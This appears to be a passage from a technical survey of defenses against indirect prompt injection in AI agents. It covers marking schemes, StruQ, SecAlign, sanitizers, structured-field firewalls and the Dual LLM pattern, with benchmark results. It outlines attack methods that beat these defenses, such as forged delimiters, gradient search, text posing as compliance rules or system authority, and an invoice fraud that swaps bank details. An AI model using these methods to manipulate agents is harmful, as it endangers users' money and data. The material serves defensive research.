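Delimiters are the weakest way to mark untrusted text. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, attacks succeeded about 60 percent of the time, and a warning in the setup text barely changed that. Adding delimiters cut the rate by about half. An attacker who learns the delimiters can type the closing one early, as in SQL injection. Hines and colleagues included delimiters only for comparison and advise against using them.

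A mark that runs through the whole text is harder to forge, especially if the software picks a new one for each call. If the mark has k characters, each drawn from a set of N, an attacker has a 1 in Nᵏ chance of guessing it. For a five-character mark drawn from a set of 20, the chance is 1 in 3.2 million. SQLCheck used random markers in a similar way, and its parser blocked every query that broke the rules. A language model, however, can read the marks correctly and still follow instructions in the marked text.

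Base64 is a standard way to write any data using only letters, digits and a few symbols. Capable models can read it directly, but GPT-3.5 Turbo made mistakes that made it worse at ordinary tasks, so Hines and colleagues recommend using the encoding only with the strongest models.

The test used 1,000 synthetic documents, each of which told the model to drop its task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarized the documents, putting marks between the words reduced the attacks' success rate from about 50 percent to 3.1 percent, and encoding the text reduced it to zero. The marks did not measurably hurt performance on four language benchmarks. The test was easy for the defense, though, because the attacks were all variations on one simple idea, nobody revised them to get around the defense, and an attack counted as a success only if it took over the model's answer completely.

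It is also unclear why the marks help. Hines and colleagues suggest that the marks make the source of the text more obvious to the model, but say they don't clearly understand the effect. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested a version that inserted a mark into emails every eight characters. It found that the marks worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger injections, and predicts that the method will work poorly in some languages. If the marks do work this way, they act more like a blocklist of familiar attack phrases than a label, and an attacker can look for phrases that still work after marking.

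Hines and colleagues compare the problem to old telephone networks, which sent control signals as tones on the same line as callers' voices. People imitated the tones to make free calls until telephone companies moved the signals to a separate channel. A language model would need a similar separation, but Hines and colleagues see no straightforward way to build it into current architectures.

### Reserved tokens in StruQ

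In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) tried to get closer to that separation by changing both the model and its input. The developer passes the prompt and the data separately, as with a parameterized query. A front end, which is ordinary code, then joins them into one sequence and uses reserved tokens to mark where each part begins. These tokens are entries in the model's vocabulary that have no other use.

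Each reserved token has a written form, and the software would convert that form into the real token wherever it appeared. The front end therefore deletes all the written forms from the data. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one copy can create another. For example, deleting "cat" from "ccatat" leaves "cat".

The model then has to learn what the tokens mean. Chen, Piet and colleagues started with models that could continue text but had not yet learned to follow instructions, and trained them on three kinds of examples:

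- About half were ordinary examples with no attack.
- In up to a quarter, the data also contained an instruction taken from another example.
- In up to another quarter, the data contained a fake answer and imitation section headings, followed by an instruction from another example.

The correct response always answered the real prompt and ignored the extra instruction. Both instructions came from the same collection, so the model couldn't tell from their wording which to follow and had to rely on their position.

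StruQ reduced the success rate of every hand-written attack on two small models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, from as much as 96 percent to 2 percent or less. The quality of ordinary answers hardly changed. With delimiters around the data but no training, the strongest hand-written attack on Llama-7B still succeeded 85 percent of the time.

Automated attacks succeeded much more often. One used a language model to rewrite the attack repeatedly, and it worked 9 percent of the time against the protected Llama and 36 percent against the protected Mistral. Another used the model's internal gradients, which show how a small change in the input would affect the output, and it worked more than half the time against both. The gradient attack requires access to the model's weights and made about 256,000 queries per example, so few attackers would use it on an ordinary document such as an invoice, but its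 success shows that the training left many weaknesses.

### Training by preference

StruQ shows the model only good answers, while *SecAlign* (2024) also shows it bad ones and trains it to prefer the good ones. SecAlign's developers did not consider it a complete solution by itself. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied an improved version to larger models, including Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

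Suppose the prompt asks for a recipe, and the data contains the word "omelette" and a question about the history of yoga. The good answer is an omelette recipe, and the bad answer is a short history of yoga. For each such pair, training reduces this loss:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(good) / π₀(good)] − β log [π(bad) / π₀(bad)] )

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability that it gave that answer before training. The function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the comparison counts. When training starts, both ratios are 1 and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the good answer and halves that of the bad one, then with β = 1 the loss falls to about 0.22.

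The original training recipe nearly always put the extra instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. In an agent, that is often the user's own request, and the trained model sometimes returned an empty response. When Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues moved about half of the extra instructions to the beginning, the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that the model completed rose from 15.5 to 84.5 percent. They also replaced example answers from an outdated OpenAI model with earlier answers from the model being trained, so that training would change that model's style less.

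Attacks on the resulting model, Meta SecAlign 70B, succeeded 1.9 percent of the time in AgentDojo, compared with 14.7 percent for the original Llama. The training also seems to have helped the model handle instructions as text. When asked to reword commands without carrying them out, it did so correctly 78.9 percent of the time, compared with 19.8 percent for the original. A reader agent needs a similar skill, since it has to report the instructions in a document without following them.

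### What the attacker cannot type

StruQ and Meta SecAlign both combine a fixed rule with a learned habit, and only the rule gives a guarantee.

| Question | What settles it | Can clever wording change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Can outside text contain a reserved token? | Ordinary code | No |
| Which part of the input does a text go into? | The application | No, if the application knows where the text came from |
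| Does the model ignore instructions in the data part? | Training | Yes |

The guarantee in the first row is as reliable as anything in web security. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues also assume that a well-written software library prevents text from escaping its assigned role. A database provides the third guarantee too, because it parses the query before it receives the bound values. But a language model still processes the data when determining what to do, and the role experiments by Ye and colleagues showed that a passage's style can influence the model more than its marker does.

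Test results suggest that commercial models haven't learned the rule in its general form either. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues gave several of them tool results containing injections. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 0.2 percent of the time in AgentDojo, where the attacker wants something harmful, and 52.6 percent of the time in SEP, which plants an unrelated question or small task in the data. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 2.3 and 74.6 percent.

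A model that treated every tool result as data would do well on both tests. These models apparently learned instead to resist text that looks like an attack, as Ye and colleagues suspected. That may be enough for a chatbot, where answering a stray question does little harm, but the change of bank details in the invoice looks no more like an attack than SEP's questions do.

### Deleting words addressed to an AI

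If a model can't be relied on to ignore instructions in untrusted text, the designer can try to remove them first. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) applies the principle that data should not contain executable instructions. Its method scans the text that an agent's tools return and deletes each token it classifies as part of an instruction to an AI system. It doesn't judge whether an instruction is malicious, and it doesn't stop the agent when it finds one.

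Training a sanitizer on ordinary instructions to AI systems avoids the shortage of realistic injections, because there are large public collections of such instructions. Das and colleagues took 2,000 samples from each of two collections and had GPT-4 label the instructions. They checked 100 samples from each labeling run by hand and found that, on average, less than 5 percent were wrong. They then trained a small model with 279 million parameters to reproduce the labels. They chose a type of model that can label text but can't follow instructions, so that an attacker couldn't give the sanitizer orders.

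A second version, CommandSans*, also learned from 5,431 synthetic tool results with known attacks inserted into them. These are the success rates on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark and agent model | No defense | CommandSans | CommandSans* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 34.7% | 5.8% | 3.5% |
| BIPIA, GPT-4o | 57.1% | 13.8% | 26.5% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4 | 46.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| SEP, GPT-4o | 68.3% | 8.8% | 5.7% |

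The extra attack examples helped on three benchmarks but made the tool worse on BIPIA, where the instructions are hidden in emails, tables, articles and code. Neither version did much for questions about code, where attacks succeeded about a third of the time with or without the tool. Das and colleagues found that on these questions the tool deleted the instruction but left the malicious code beside it.

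CommandSans does moderate damage to useful content. Without an attack, it raised GPT-4o's task completion on AgentDojo from 69 to 74 percent but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 79 to 68 percent. Each task is worth about one percentage point, so some of this is probably noise, but a loss of 11 tasks is hard to call negligible. On SEP, the cleaned text exactly matched the original, attack-free text only 82 percent of the time. Most of the differences were small, and some may have been leftover pieces of the attack rather than lost content. Small losses matter more in an invoice, where a missing digit changes the amount, than in a summary.

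Das and colleagues also invited experts to attack an email agent. The attackers could read its source code and see which words the sanitizer had deleted, but they couldn't download the trained model. They succeeded 34.4 percent of the time without the defense and 2.8 percent with it. One of the two methods that worked exploited how the sanitizer splits words into tokens, and the team trained CommandSans* partly to stop this.

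The other appeared in only one of 360 submissions and is harder to fix. It presented the request as another organization's compliance rules, with no direct order to the agent. Lisichkin's attack on the triage agent worked similarly. One success in 360 is encouraging, but the experts were still learning how the defense worked, and attackers can reuse wording that works.

### A filter that knows the task

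A sanitizer that ignores context will sometimes delete text the user wanted. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an email that lists someone's tasks for the week. Every line is an instruction, so a tool that deleted all instructions would leave an agent nothing to summarize. CommandSans handles some of these cases by keeping instructions addressed to people. DataFilter is a language model that receives the trusted request and the untrusted text, then outputs a version of the text without the instructions unrelated to the request.

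Wang and colleagues report that the tool reduced attack success from over 40 percent to about 2 percent, averaged over three benchmarks, and reduced performance on ordinary tasks by about 1 percent. PromptArmor, a similar tool that relies on a general commercial model, let 5.9 percent of attacks succeed and reduced performance by 4.1 percent. Sandwiching, a simple method that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, let 22.8 percent succeed.

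Context makes DataFilter more precise, but because it writes out the whole text again, it could change words, while CommandSans can only delete them. DataFilter is also built from a language model, so it may itself be open to injection. Das and colleagues avoided this risk by using a model that can't follow instructions. Wang and colleagues did not test DataFilter against attacks optimized by automated search, and they acknowledge that the most sophisticated attacks may get through.

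### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Nasr and colleagues also ran their adaptive attacks against three of the marking and training methods:

| Defense | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | About 1% | Over 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| StruQ | 0 to 2% | Every case tested |

The StruQ row isn't directly comparable with the others. Its fixed figures come from the original paper's hand-written attacks, and in both tests the attacker only tried to make the model print a chosen phrase. The other two rows come from AgentDojo, where the attacker tries to make an agent misuse its tools.

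The Spotlighting figure also needs a qualification, because Nasr and colleagues describe Spotlighting as a method that uses delimiters, the version that Hines and colleagues advise against. Random marks or encoding might have lasted longer, but there is little reason to expect them to hold. Many of the successful attacks worked without forging a boundary, by presenting the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. A model can correctly identify such text as external and still treat the claim as true.

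Most of the attacks that succeeded against the trained models imitated text from the system itself. The reserved tokens worked as intended, since the attacker never managed to type one, but the models followed ordinary words that sounded as if they came from someone with authority.

Nasr and colleagues compare the problem to image recognition, where researchers spent years training models to resist manipulated pictures. Models trained on a fixed set of manipulated pictures failed against new ones. Training gave meaningful protection only when it included a search for new attacks as the model learned, and even then only against the kinds of attack used in training.

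Nobody has attacked CommandSans or DataFilter on this scale, since Nasr and colleagues did not include a removal tool. The low attack success rates reported for these two tools are therefore the same kind of evidence as the figures in the middle column of the table.

### A public competition

The models in those tests are now old, and AI companies have put a lot of work into training newer ones to resist injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the best public evidence of how well this works. It reports on a three-week competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. In one scenario, the attacker had to get an assistant that was checking for urgent email to mark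 a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

Attackers succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5 percent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus looks less secure when measured by scenario, because at least one attacker succeeded against it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted toward the results. Successes also kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, so attackers were still finding weaknesses in even the strongest models.

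The conditions favored the attackers in some ways. They could see the conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, and Dziemian and colleagues asked the companies to switch off any additional filters. But an attack had only one turn to work, and participants varied in experience, with a few skilled people disproportionately affecting the results. The rates are most useful for comparing models.

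Training matters in that comparison. General ability, measured by a test of difficult science questions, had only a weak and statistically insignificant relationship with resistance to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had nearly the same score on that test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. Resistance varied with the company that trained the model, and models from Anthropic and OpenAI were among the most resistant. The comparison also included Meta SecAlign 70B, one of the open-weight models, which were generally less resistant.

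One attack template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the other models between 44 and 81 percent of the time, whereas attacks that worked only on weak models rarely succeeded against strong ones. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the weakness comes from how models learn to follow instructions in general, and that developers also need defenses outside the model that keep untrusted text from influencing decisions about what the agent does.

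The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists repeat rounds of the competition in April, June, July and August 2026, and describes a newer contest with large prizes for attacks on complete commercial agents.

### When more training attacks give a weaker defense

Developers usually improve a model's resistance to attacks by running an automated attacker against it, collecting the attacks that work and training the model on them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a better attacker often does not lead to a better defense.

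*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test in which researchers ran two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith produced 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer produced 4,282. The researchers trained a copy of the model on each collection, then tried three new kinds of attack on both copies. The strongest succeeded 47.5 percent of the time against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection and 27.5 percent of the time against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

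Those percentages represent 19 and 11 tasks out of 40, so the difference in a single comparison could be luck. But the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups the team tried, which makes luck less likely. The team had also chosen the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded against the unprotected model on them.

He and colleagues think the larger collection contained too many copies of the same idea. Once an attack program finds a trick that works, it can earn its reward by repeating it. Both programs encourage variety, but they measure it by how much the text differs, which rephrasing can satisfy. The model then learns to resist thousands of versions of a few tricks.

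The PIPETTE system breaks successful attacks down into recurring components. It gives the attack program an extra reward for successes that the known components don't explain, which pushes it toward new methods. The model being trained to resist these attacks gets feedback on individual tokens instead of a single score for the whole task. With a single score, a model can learn to give up whenever the data looks suspicious, which defeats the attack but leaves the user's task undone.

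The results are far better than Meta SecAlign's. Across three models, attackers that rewrote their text over about 250 attempts succeeded on at most 10 percent of the 40 difficult tasks. The protected Qwen3-4B completed 65 percent of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the original model did.

It is too early to conclude that training now works. Nasr and colleagues allowed up to 800 attempts to break other people's defenses, while He and colleagues were testing their own. Forty tasks are also too few to measure a low attack success rate, because a true rate of 5 percent would produce no successes about one time in eight. Many methods in this section had results this good until someone else attacked them. But PIPETTE's developers used adaptive attacks from the beginning, which makes their evidence stronger than a low success rate against a fixed list of attacks.

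### A subagent that has to take orders

All of these methods were designed for an agent that has one trusted user and reads untrusted documents. A subagent is in a different position because its job is to carry out instructions from another AI system.

A company could put CommandSans in three places in the invoice system. One is before the reader agent, where it would remove a crude injection from an invoice without blocking the payment. It would probably not remove the thief's sentence, because that sentence is addressed to the customer, not to an AI. Das and colleagues' example of correct labeling includes an email that asks its recipient to pay money into the sender's bank account, and that request rightly stays in place. DataFilter probably wouldn't remove the thief's sentence either, since bank details are relevant to paying an invoice.

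Deleting instructions from the reader agent's messages to the orchestrator could cause harm. Suppose the reader agent noticed the new account number and added, "Do not pay this until someone has called the supplier." That is an instruction to an AI system, so a sanitizer working as designed would delete the warning and pass on the account number.

If CommandSans filtered the payments agent's input, it would delete the payment order itself. To prevent this, the developer would have to exempt messages from the orchestrator, but one of those messages contains the thief's account number. If DataFilter received the employee's original request, it could remove orders unrelated to paying invoices, such as one to run a program from a web page, but it still couldn't detect that the account number was wrong.

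Marking has the same problem. A well-trained payments agent will ignore the orchestrator's message if it goes into the data part, but will follow all of it, including any instructions that came from the invoice, if it goes into the prompt part. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues acknowledge that Meta SecAlign can't protect an agent that has to decide for itself which part of its input to follow.

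The orchestrator could instead split its message, putting a standard payment order in the prompt part and the supplier, amount and account number in the data part. The payments agent would then know what to do without taking any instructions from the invoice. This works only if the developer has decided beforehand what a payment order looks like and which details may vary, which makes the agents' messages closer to forms with fixed fields than to free text.

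## Converting agent messages into fixed fields

If a message must fit a fixed set of fields, an instruction that fits none of them can't reach the receiver. Abdelnabi and colleagues applied this idea in their Language Converter Firewall, which protects an assistant that arranges things for a user by exchanging messages with other companies' agents. The firewall turns each incoming message into a short record of permitted facts, and the assistant reads only that record. Web developers use a similar allow-list for table names, but this one covers everything the other agent can send.

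### Keys, values and types

Each kind of task has its own protocol, with three parts:

- K is the set of permitted keys, which are the names of the fields.
- V gives the permitted values for each key, either as a complete list or as a type.
- T contains the type rules for values that nobody can list in advance, such as numbers and dates.

These are some of the fields for travel planning:

| Key | What it may contain |
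|---|---|
| `room_type` | Standard, superior, deluxe, suite or other |
| `star_rating` | A whole number from 1 to 5 |
| `price_per_night` | A decimal number |
| `requested_dates` | Two dates in a fixed pattern |
| `dietary_requirements_needed` | Yes or no |
| `property_name` | Text, which the software replaces before the assistant reads it |

The protocol has no field for a general message or request. The other agent can ask for information only through yes-or-no fields, like the one about dietary requirements. If it adds that the offer ends tonight, or that company rules require an answer, those words have no field, so the assistant never reads them.

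### One message from a travel agent

Abdelnabi and colleagues follow one message through the firewall. A travel agent recommends two Berlin hotels for March 15 to 18, a four-star Marriott at €145 a night with breakfast and a three-star Hampton Inn at €89. It praises the Marriott's spa, then mentions that the user works in tech, asks for the employer's name so it can look for a corporate discount, and asks about the user's usual travel budget.

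A language model reads this message together with the protocol and writes a candidate record. Conventional parsing code would be harder to manipulate, but it would have to anticipate every way of writing a price or a date. In the example, the model fills in the hotel details correctly but also makes up keys for the employer's name, a note about corporate rates, and the promised savings.

A conventional program then checks the record. It deletes every key that isn't in the protocol, including those three, and every value that isn't on the list or doesn't have the right type. For a range of dates, it checks each date separately.

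The hotel names still need handling, because nobody can list every hotel in advance and a hostile agent could hide a command in a name. The program therefore replaces each name with an identifier and keeps a private table matching identifiers to names. When the assistant's reply requests `hotel_1`, the program puts the real name back into the outgoing message.

| In the travel agent's message | In the record the assistant reads |
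|---|---|
| Marriott Potsdamer Platz | `hotel_1` |
| Four stars, €145 a night, breakfast included | 4, 145.0, EUR, yes |
| March 15 to 18 | 2025-03-15 to 2025-03-18 |
| A question about the user's budget | `budget_confirmation_needed`: yes |
| A request for the employer's name | Nothing |
| The promised discount | Nothing |
| Praise for the spa | Nothing |

The protocol allows the budget question because honest travel agents ask it too. The mention of the spa is harmless, but the protocol drops it because it has no field for it.

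### Learning the fields from honest conversations

Writing such a protocol by hand would be slow, and a developer would probably forget things that honest agents need to communicate. Abdelnabi and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write it instead. The model read conversations between an assistant and an honest service agent, one at a time, and revised its draft after each. It had to identify the kinds of information the agents exchanged, list the possible values where it could, choose a data type where it couldn't, and use text fields only for names. A person can then review the draft, as the team did to keep text fields to a minimum.

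They left attacks out of this material because a model that had read an attempt to extract medical records might have added a key for them, which later attackers could have used to request those records.

The learning material came from two simulated users per domain, with four conversations each. The resulting protocols had between 112 and 217 keys. When the team repeated the process for travel planning with less material, the firewalls still stopped nearly all attacks in a small test. With half the material, one of 12 privacy attacks succeeded and no security attacks did. With a quarter, one security attack succeeded and no privacy attacks did.

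This suggests a few conversations are enough, but they all came from the same simulation as the test. Real travel agents would presumably mention many more things than a simulated one with a fixed database, so a protocol for real use would need more examples and regular revision. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee a complete protocol.

### The test on ConVerse

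The main test used *ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025), a benchmark in which a user's assistant deals with a service provider's hostile agent. It contains 864 attacks across travel, real estate and insurance, with 12 simulated users. In 611 of the attacks, the hostile agent tries to extract personal information. The other 253 are security attacks, in which it tries to change what the assistant does. In about 61 percent of the security attacks, it pushes products that the user doesn't want or can't afford. In the rest, it tries to make the assistant cancel existing plans or send harmful emails.

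Few of these attacks look like conventional injections. In one, an estate agent recommends a $485,000 house to a user with a $450,000 budget, and talks about rising prices and rival buyers. Claude Sonnet 4 recommended going ahead when it had no protection. With protection, it received the price, size and general location but none of the sales talk, and it asked for houses within the budget.

Abdelnabi and colleagues tested four models. In each run, the same model played the assistant, the hostile agent and the software holding the user's data, so a stronger assistant also faced a stronger attacker. GPT-5 judged every result by comparing the conversation with success criteria written in advance.

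They also used another component, the Data Abstraction Firewall, which makes the user's personal data less detailed before the assistant reads it. For example, it reduces a street address to "London region". These are the success rates of security attacks in travel planning:

| Model | No firewall | Both firewalls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 1.1% |
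| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.3% | 1.1% |

For GPT-5, the team also tested each firewall separately. Security attacks succeeded 1.1 percent of the time with only the language converter and 30.8 percent of the time with only data abstraction, which shows that the converter provides most of the protection. Attacks succeeded slightly less often with the converter alone than with both firewalls, but those rates match one and three successes in 92 attacks. The 95 percent confidence intervals run from about 0.2 to 5.9 percent and from about 1.1 to 9.2 percent, so the results don't show that adding data abstraction does harm.

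Defending against privacy attacks required both the converter and data abstraction. The attacks succeeded 88.5 percent of the time against unprotected GPT-5, 20.7 percent with the converter alone, 29.3 percent with data abstraction alone, and 7.8 percent with both. The converter can remove a suspicious question, but an assistant may still reveal too much when answering a permitted one.

Two of the benchmark's three authors also worked on the firewalls, and they wrote the attacks to fool assistants in general, not to get past this defense. The simulation also tells the hostile agent to give up after a few turns if the assistant resists. These limitations matter less here than they did for detectors, because rewording a message can't add a key to the protocol. They matter most for attacks that use the permitted fields, which a determined attacker would concentrate on.

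### What happened to the assistant's work

The firewalls usually didn't make the assistant worse at planning. In the security tests on travel planning, the converter alone raised the average rating of GPT-5's plans from 7.7 to 8.3 out of 10. The plans included 94.5 percent of the required parts, down from 95.4 percent, but this drop is within the margin of error.

Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that the assistant works better without distracting sales talk and irrelevant personal details. But these ratings come from conversations with a hostile agent, so some of the gain may come from stopping attacks that would have ruined the plan. In the privacy tests across all three domains, however, GPT-5's plans with both firewalls included 91.5 percent of the required parts, down from 96.6 percent.

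One of the paper's examples shows a drawback that these scores don't measure. An agent arranging climbing and scuba diving asked for the user's prescriptions, supposedly to check that the activities were safe. Without the firewalls, the assistant listed them, including an antidepressant. When the firewalls were on, they dropped the question because the protocol had no key for prescriptions. The assistant then told the agent that the user had no special medical requirements and asked it to finalize both activities.

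The benchmark counts this as a success because nothing leaked. But a real diving company has good reason to ask about medication, and this one received false reassurance. A safer firewall would notify the assistant that it had removed a question, perhaps with a yes-or-no field, so the assistant could refer the matter to the user instead of continuing as if nobody had asked.

### A valid value can be false

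The firewall guarantees only the format of what the assistant reads. The checking program catches unknown keys and invalid values, but not every error or manipulation that survives the conversion, as Abdelnabi and colleagues claim it does. If a hostile message causes the converter to write €89 where the price is €145, the record passes because €89 is a valid price.

The converter's weakness matters more when a text combines information from several sources than when it all comes from one. If a web page shows a hotel's price above its guests' reviews, a hostile review could lead the converter to misreport the price, even though the reviewer can't edit the price on the page. A dishonest travel agent doesn't need to manipulate the converter, since it can quote a false price itself.

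Abdelnabi and colleagues accept that false values can get through the firewall, and that it may even make them harder to notice, since a fabricated offer looks less suspicious without pushy language. They regard this as ordinary fraud, which markets already handle through booking confirmations, reputation and legal liability. They also suggest comparing prices with a trusted source and flagging implausible ones, such as €30 for a five-star hotel in central Paris.

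A hostile agent can mislead with choices that the protocol permits, without saying anything false. About three-quarters of the security attacks that still succeeded with both firewalls in place tried to steer the user's preferences, mostly in insurance. The hostile agent offered real products that the user didn't need, which fitted the protocol as well as any other product. The remaining failures were the assistant's own mistakes. In one, the user asked it to tell a manager that the user would be unavailable, and it sent the manager the details of the holiday.

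### How much an attacker can still choose

The size of the form limits the attacker's influence. *Trident* (2026), which describes a system for metering how far untrusted text can steer an agent, measures that limit in bits. A field with n permitted values can carry up to log₂ n bits, so a yes-or-no field can carry one bit. The capacities of independent fields add up.

Take a form with five fields that each allow eight values:

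- Possible messages: 8⁵ = 32,768
- Capacity: 5 × log₂ 8 = 15 bits

This form allows only 32,768 possible messages, so each one carries at most 15 bits. Two characters of plain text normally take up 16 bits, so the form can't carry even a short command. A developer could also run the receiving agent on every possible message and look for any that cause trouble, which is impossible with free text.

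Realistic forms carry more information. A price between €0 and €9,999.99 has a million possible values, so it carries about 20 bits, more than the whole 15-bit form above. Capacity also grows with every message, so ten of those forms carry 150 bits. Trident therefore limits the total number of bits for the whole task. On tasks where the agent had to read untrusted content before it knew what to do, the median run used between 19 and 26 bits for such answers, depending on the model.

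A form with a small capacity can still be unsafe. *Trident* points out that a single bit can select a harmful action if the system's rules permit it. A yes-or-no field that releases a payment could be disastrous, whereas a form that lets the attacker choose among 32,768 hotel bookings may be harmless if the user would accept any of them.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a system that ranks data types by how much information they can carry, from yes-or-no values up to unlimited text, and uses that ranking in access rules. A rule can let a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted document influence an important action while blocking text from the same document.

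### Forms that still contain free text

Many agent systems already use structured messages without gaining this protection. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical format, with fields for the sender, the receiver, one of eight message types such as "request" or "inform", and the content. The message type carries only three bits, but the content is natural language of any length, and the software inserts it directly into the receiving agent's prompt. The format helps software deliver messages but does not restrict what an attacker can write in the content field. The schema check in Paul and Nandy's six-agent system has the same weakness in any field that can hold a sentence.

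Short text fields are a compromise. In *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the main agent decides which fields it needs before it calls a tool, such as a name and an email address. A separate worker agent then reads the tool's result and fills them in. The system also uses one model to check the worker's tool calls and another to remove instructions. Together, these measures reduced the success rate of standard attacks on AgentDojo from 30.7 to 0.8 percent with GPT-4o-mini.

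The fields could still contain hostile text. When an automated attacker revised its attacks against the system, the success rate rose to 2.1 percent overall and 6.9 percent on banking tasks. The system's code accepted any reply in valid JSON, a standard format for structured data, without strictly enforcing the list of fields. One attack that Wen and colleagues wrote by hand tried to make the worker add an extra field. The firewall's checking program would have deleted that field and replaced any text in the permitted fields with identifiers.

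Replacing names with identifiers also discards information. An assistant given only `hotel_1` can't use any information it already has about the hotel, and sometimes the name itself contains the information that matters. This loss is acceptable for hotels, because star rating, price and location cover most of what a traveler needs.

### Tasks that don't fit a form

Abdelnabi and colleagues say that their method can't protect a general-purpose application such as a search engine built on a language model, because the model has to read whatever is on the web pages. They also expect problems with programming and open-ended collaboration, where most fields would have to contain text. The protection would then depend mainly on identifiers, which could make the messages much less useful.

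Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. They also used one agent to read untrusted text and another to act, but allowed only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list to pass between them.

| Agent | What it receives | Tasks completed, before and after | Attack success, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
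| Shopping | Two scores for each product review | 21.8%, 22.4% | 31.7%, 0% |
| Scheduling | A list of possible meeting times | 90.0%, 91.0% | 63.0%, 0% |
| Bug fixing | The type of bug and where it may be in the code | 68.3%, 45.0% | 98.9%, 0% |

A review or a meeting request loses little when it is reduced to a few numbers, but a bug report loses the explanation of what went wrong. Without that explanation, the agent fixed about a third fewer bugs. Jacob and colleagues tried many designs before choosing the bug report fields, so the loss probably isn't due to a careless choice.

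The guarantee does not cover false information, but a designer can limit its effect, as in the shopping agent. A hostile reviewer might still get the reading agent to give a product the lowest possible score. The shopping agent uses the median score of all the reviews, so one dishonest review among many would barely change the result.

### A form for the invoice

Suppose the company with the three payment agents put this firewall between the reader agent and the orchestrator. If a model learned the protocol from honest invoices, which contain a bank account number, the protocol would almost certainly include a field for it. The firewall would delete the thief's polite sentence but still pass on the thief's account number in that field.

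Replacing the account number with an identifier wouldn't help, because the orchestrator would order a payment to `account_1` and the software would then restore the thief's number.

The developer could limit the field to a list of accounts already on file, which would exclude the thief's. But if the company has one account on file for each supplier, the form doesn't need an account field, because the system can look up the account by the supplier's name. *Trident* uses this approach in a very similar example, where a caterer's emailed invoice contains a line about new bank details. The system may pay only accounts in the company's supplier records, up to $5,000. A hostile email can still influence the amount and which of three approved suppliers gets the money, but it can't add an account.

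The reader agent also needs a way to report that an invoice gives a different bank account from the one on file. Without a field for this, the firewall would delete the warning, just as CommandSans would. A yes-or-no field is enough if both answers are safe. "No" would lead to a payment to the account on file, and "yes" would make an employee call the supplier on a number from the company's records. Even if the thief controlled the answer, they couldn't use it to collect the money.

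A form can also protect the order to the payments agent, which marking and deletion could not. The order would contain an operation from a short list, a supplier from the company's records and an amount below the cap. The payments agent could then obey the orchestrator without reading a sentence that anyone outside the company had influenced.

New suppliers remain a problem, because the company has no account on file for them and somebody has to enter the first one.

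## Passing data and instructions through separate channels

Fixed fields work only for messages whose content a developer can predict. Outside text can stay free-form if the developer controls which model reads it. In this approach, a model with no tools reads the text, and a separate model chooses the actions without ever seeing it.

### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a personal assistant with three parts:

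- A privileged model takes requests from the user and can call tools.
- A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other outside text. It has no tools, and the designer assumes that it may start obeying an attacker at any moment.
- A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and carries values between the two models.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch the email, and the controller stores it under a name such as `$VAR1`. The privileged model receives only that name. When it requests a summary of `$VAR1`, the controller puts the email into the quarantined model's prompt, stores the answer as `$VAR2`, and shows the user the summary. An instruction hidden in the email can corrupt the summary, but it never reaches a model that has tools.

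Willison lets the controller pass on the quarantined model's answer if the model only has to pick from a fixed list of categories, because the controller can check the answer first, much as the Language Converter Firewall does. For all other output, the controller passes on only a name that stands for the text, even after several models have processed it in turn, because each of them may pass the injection along. Willison calls the design "pretty bad" because it makes the software complicated and a single mistake that lets text through would undo the protection. It also fails if someone tricks the user into pasting hostile text into a request.

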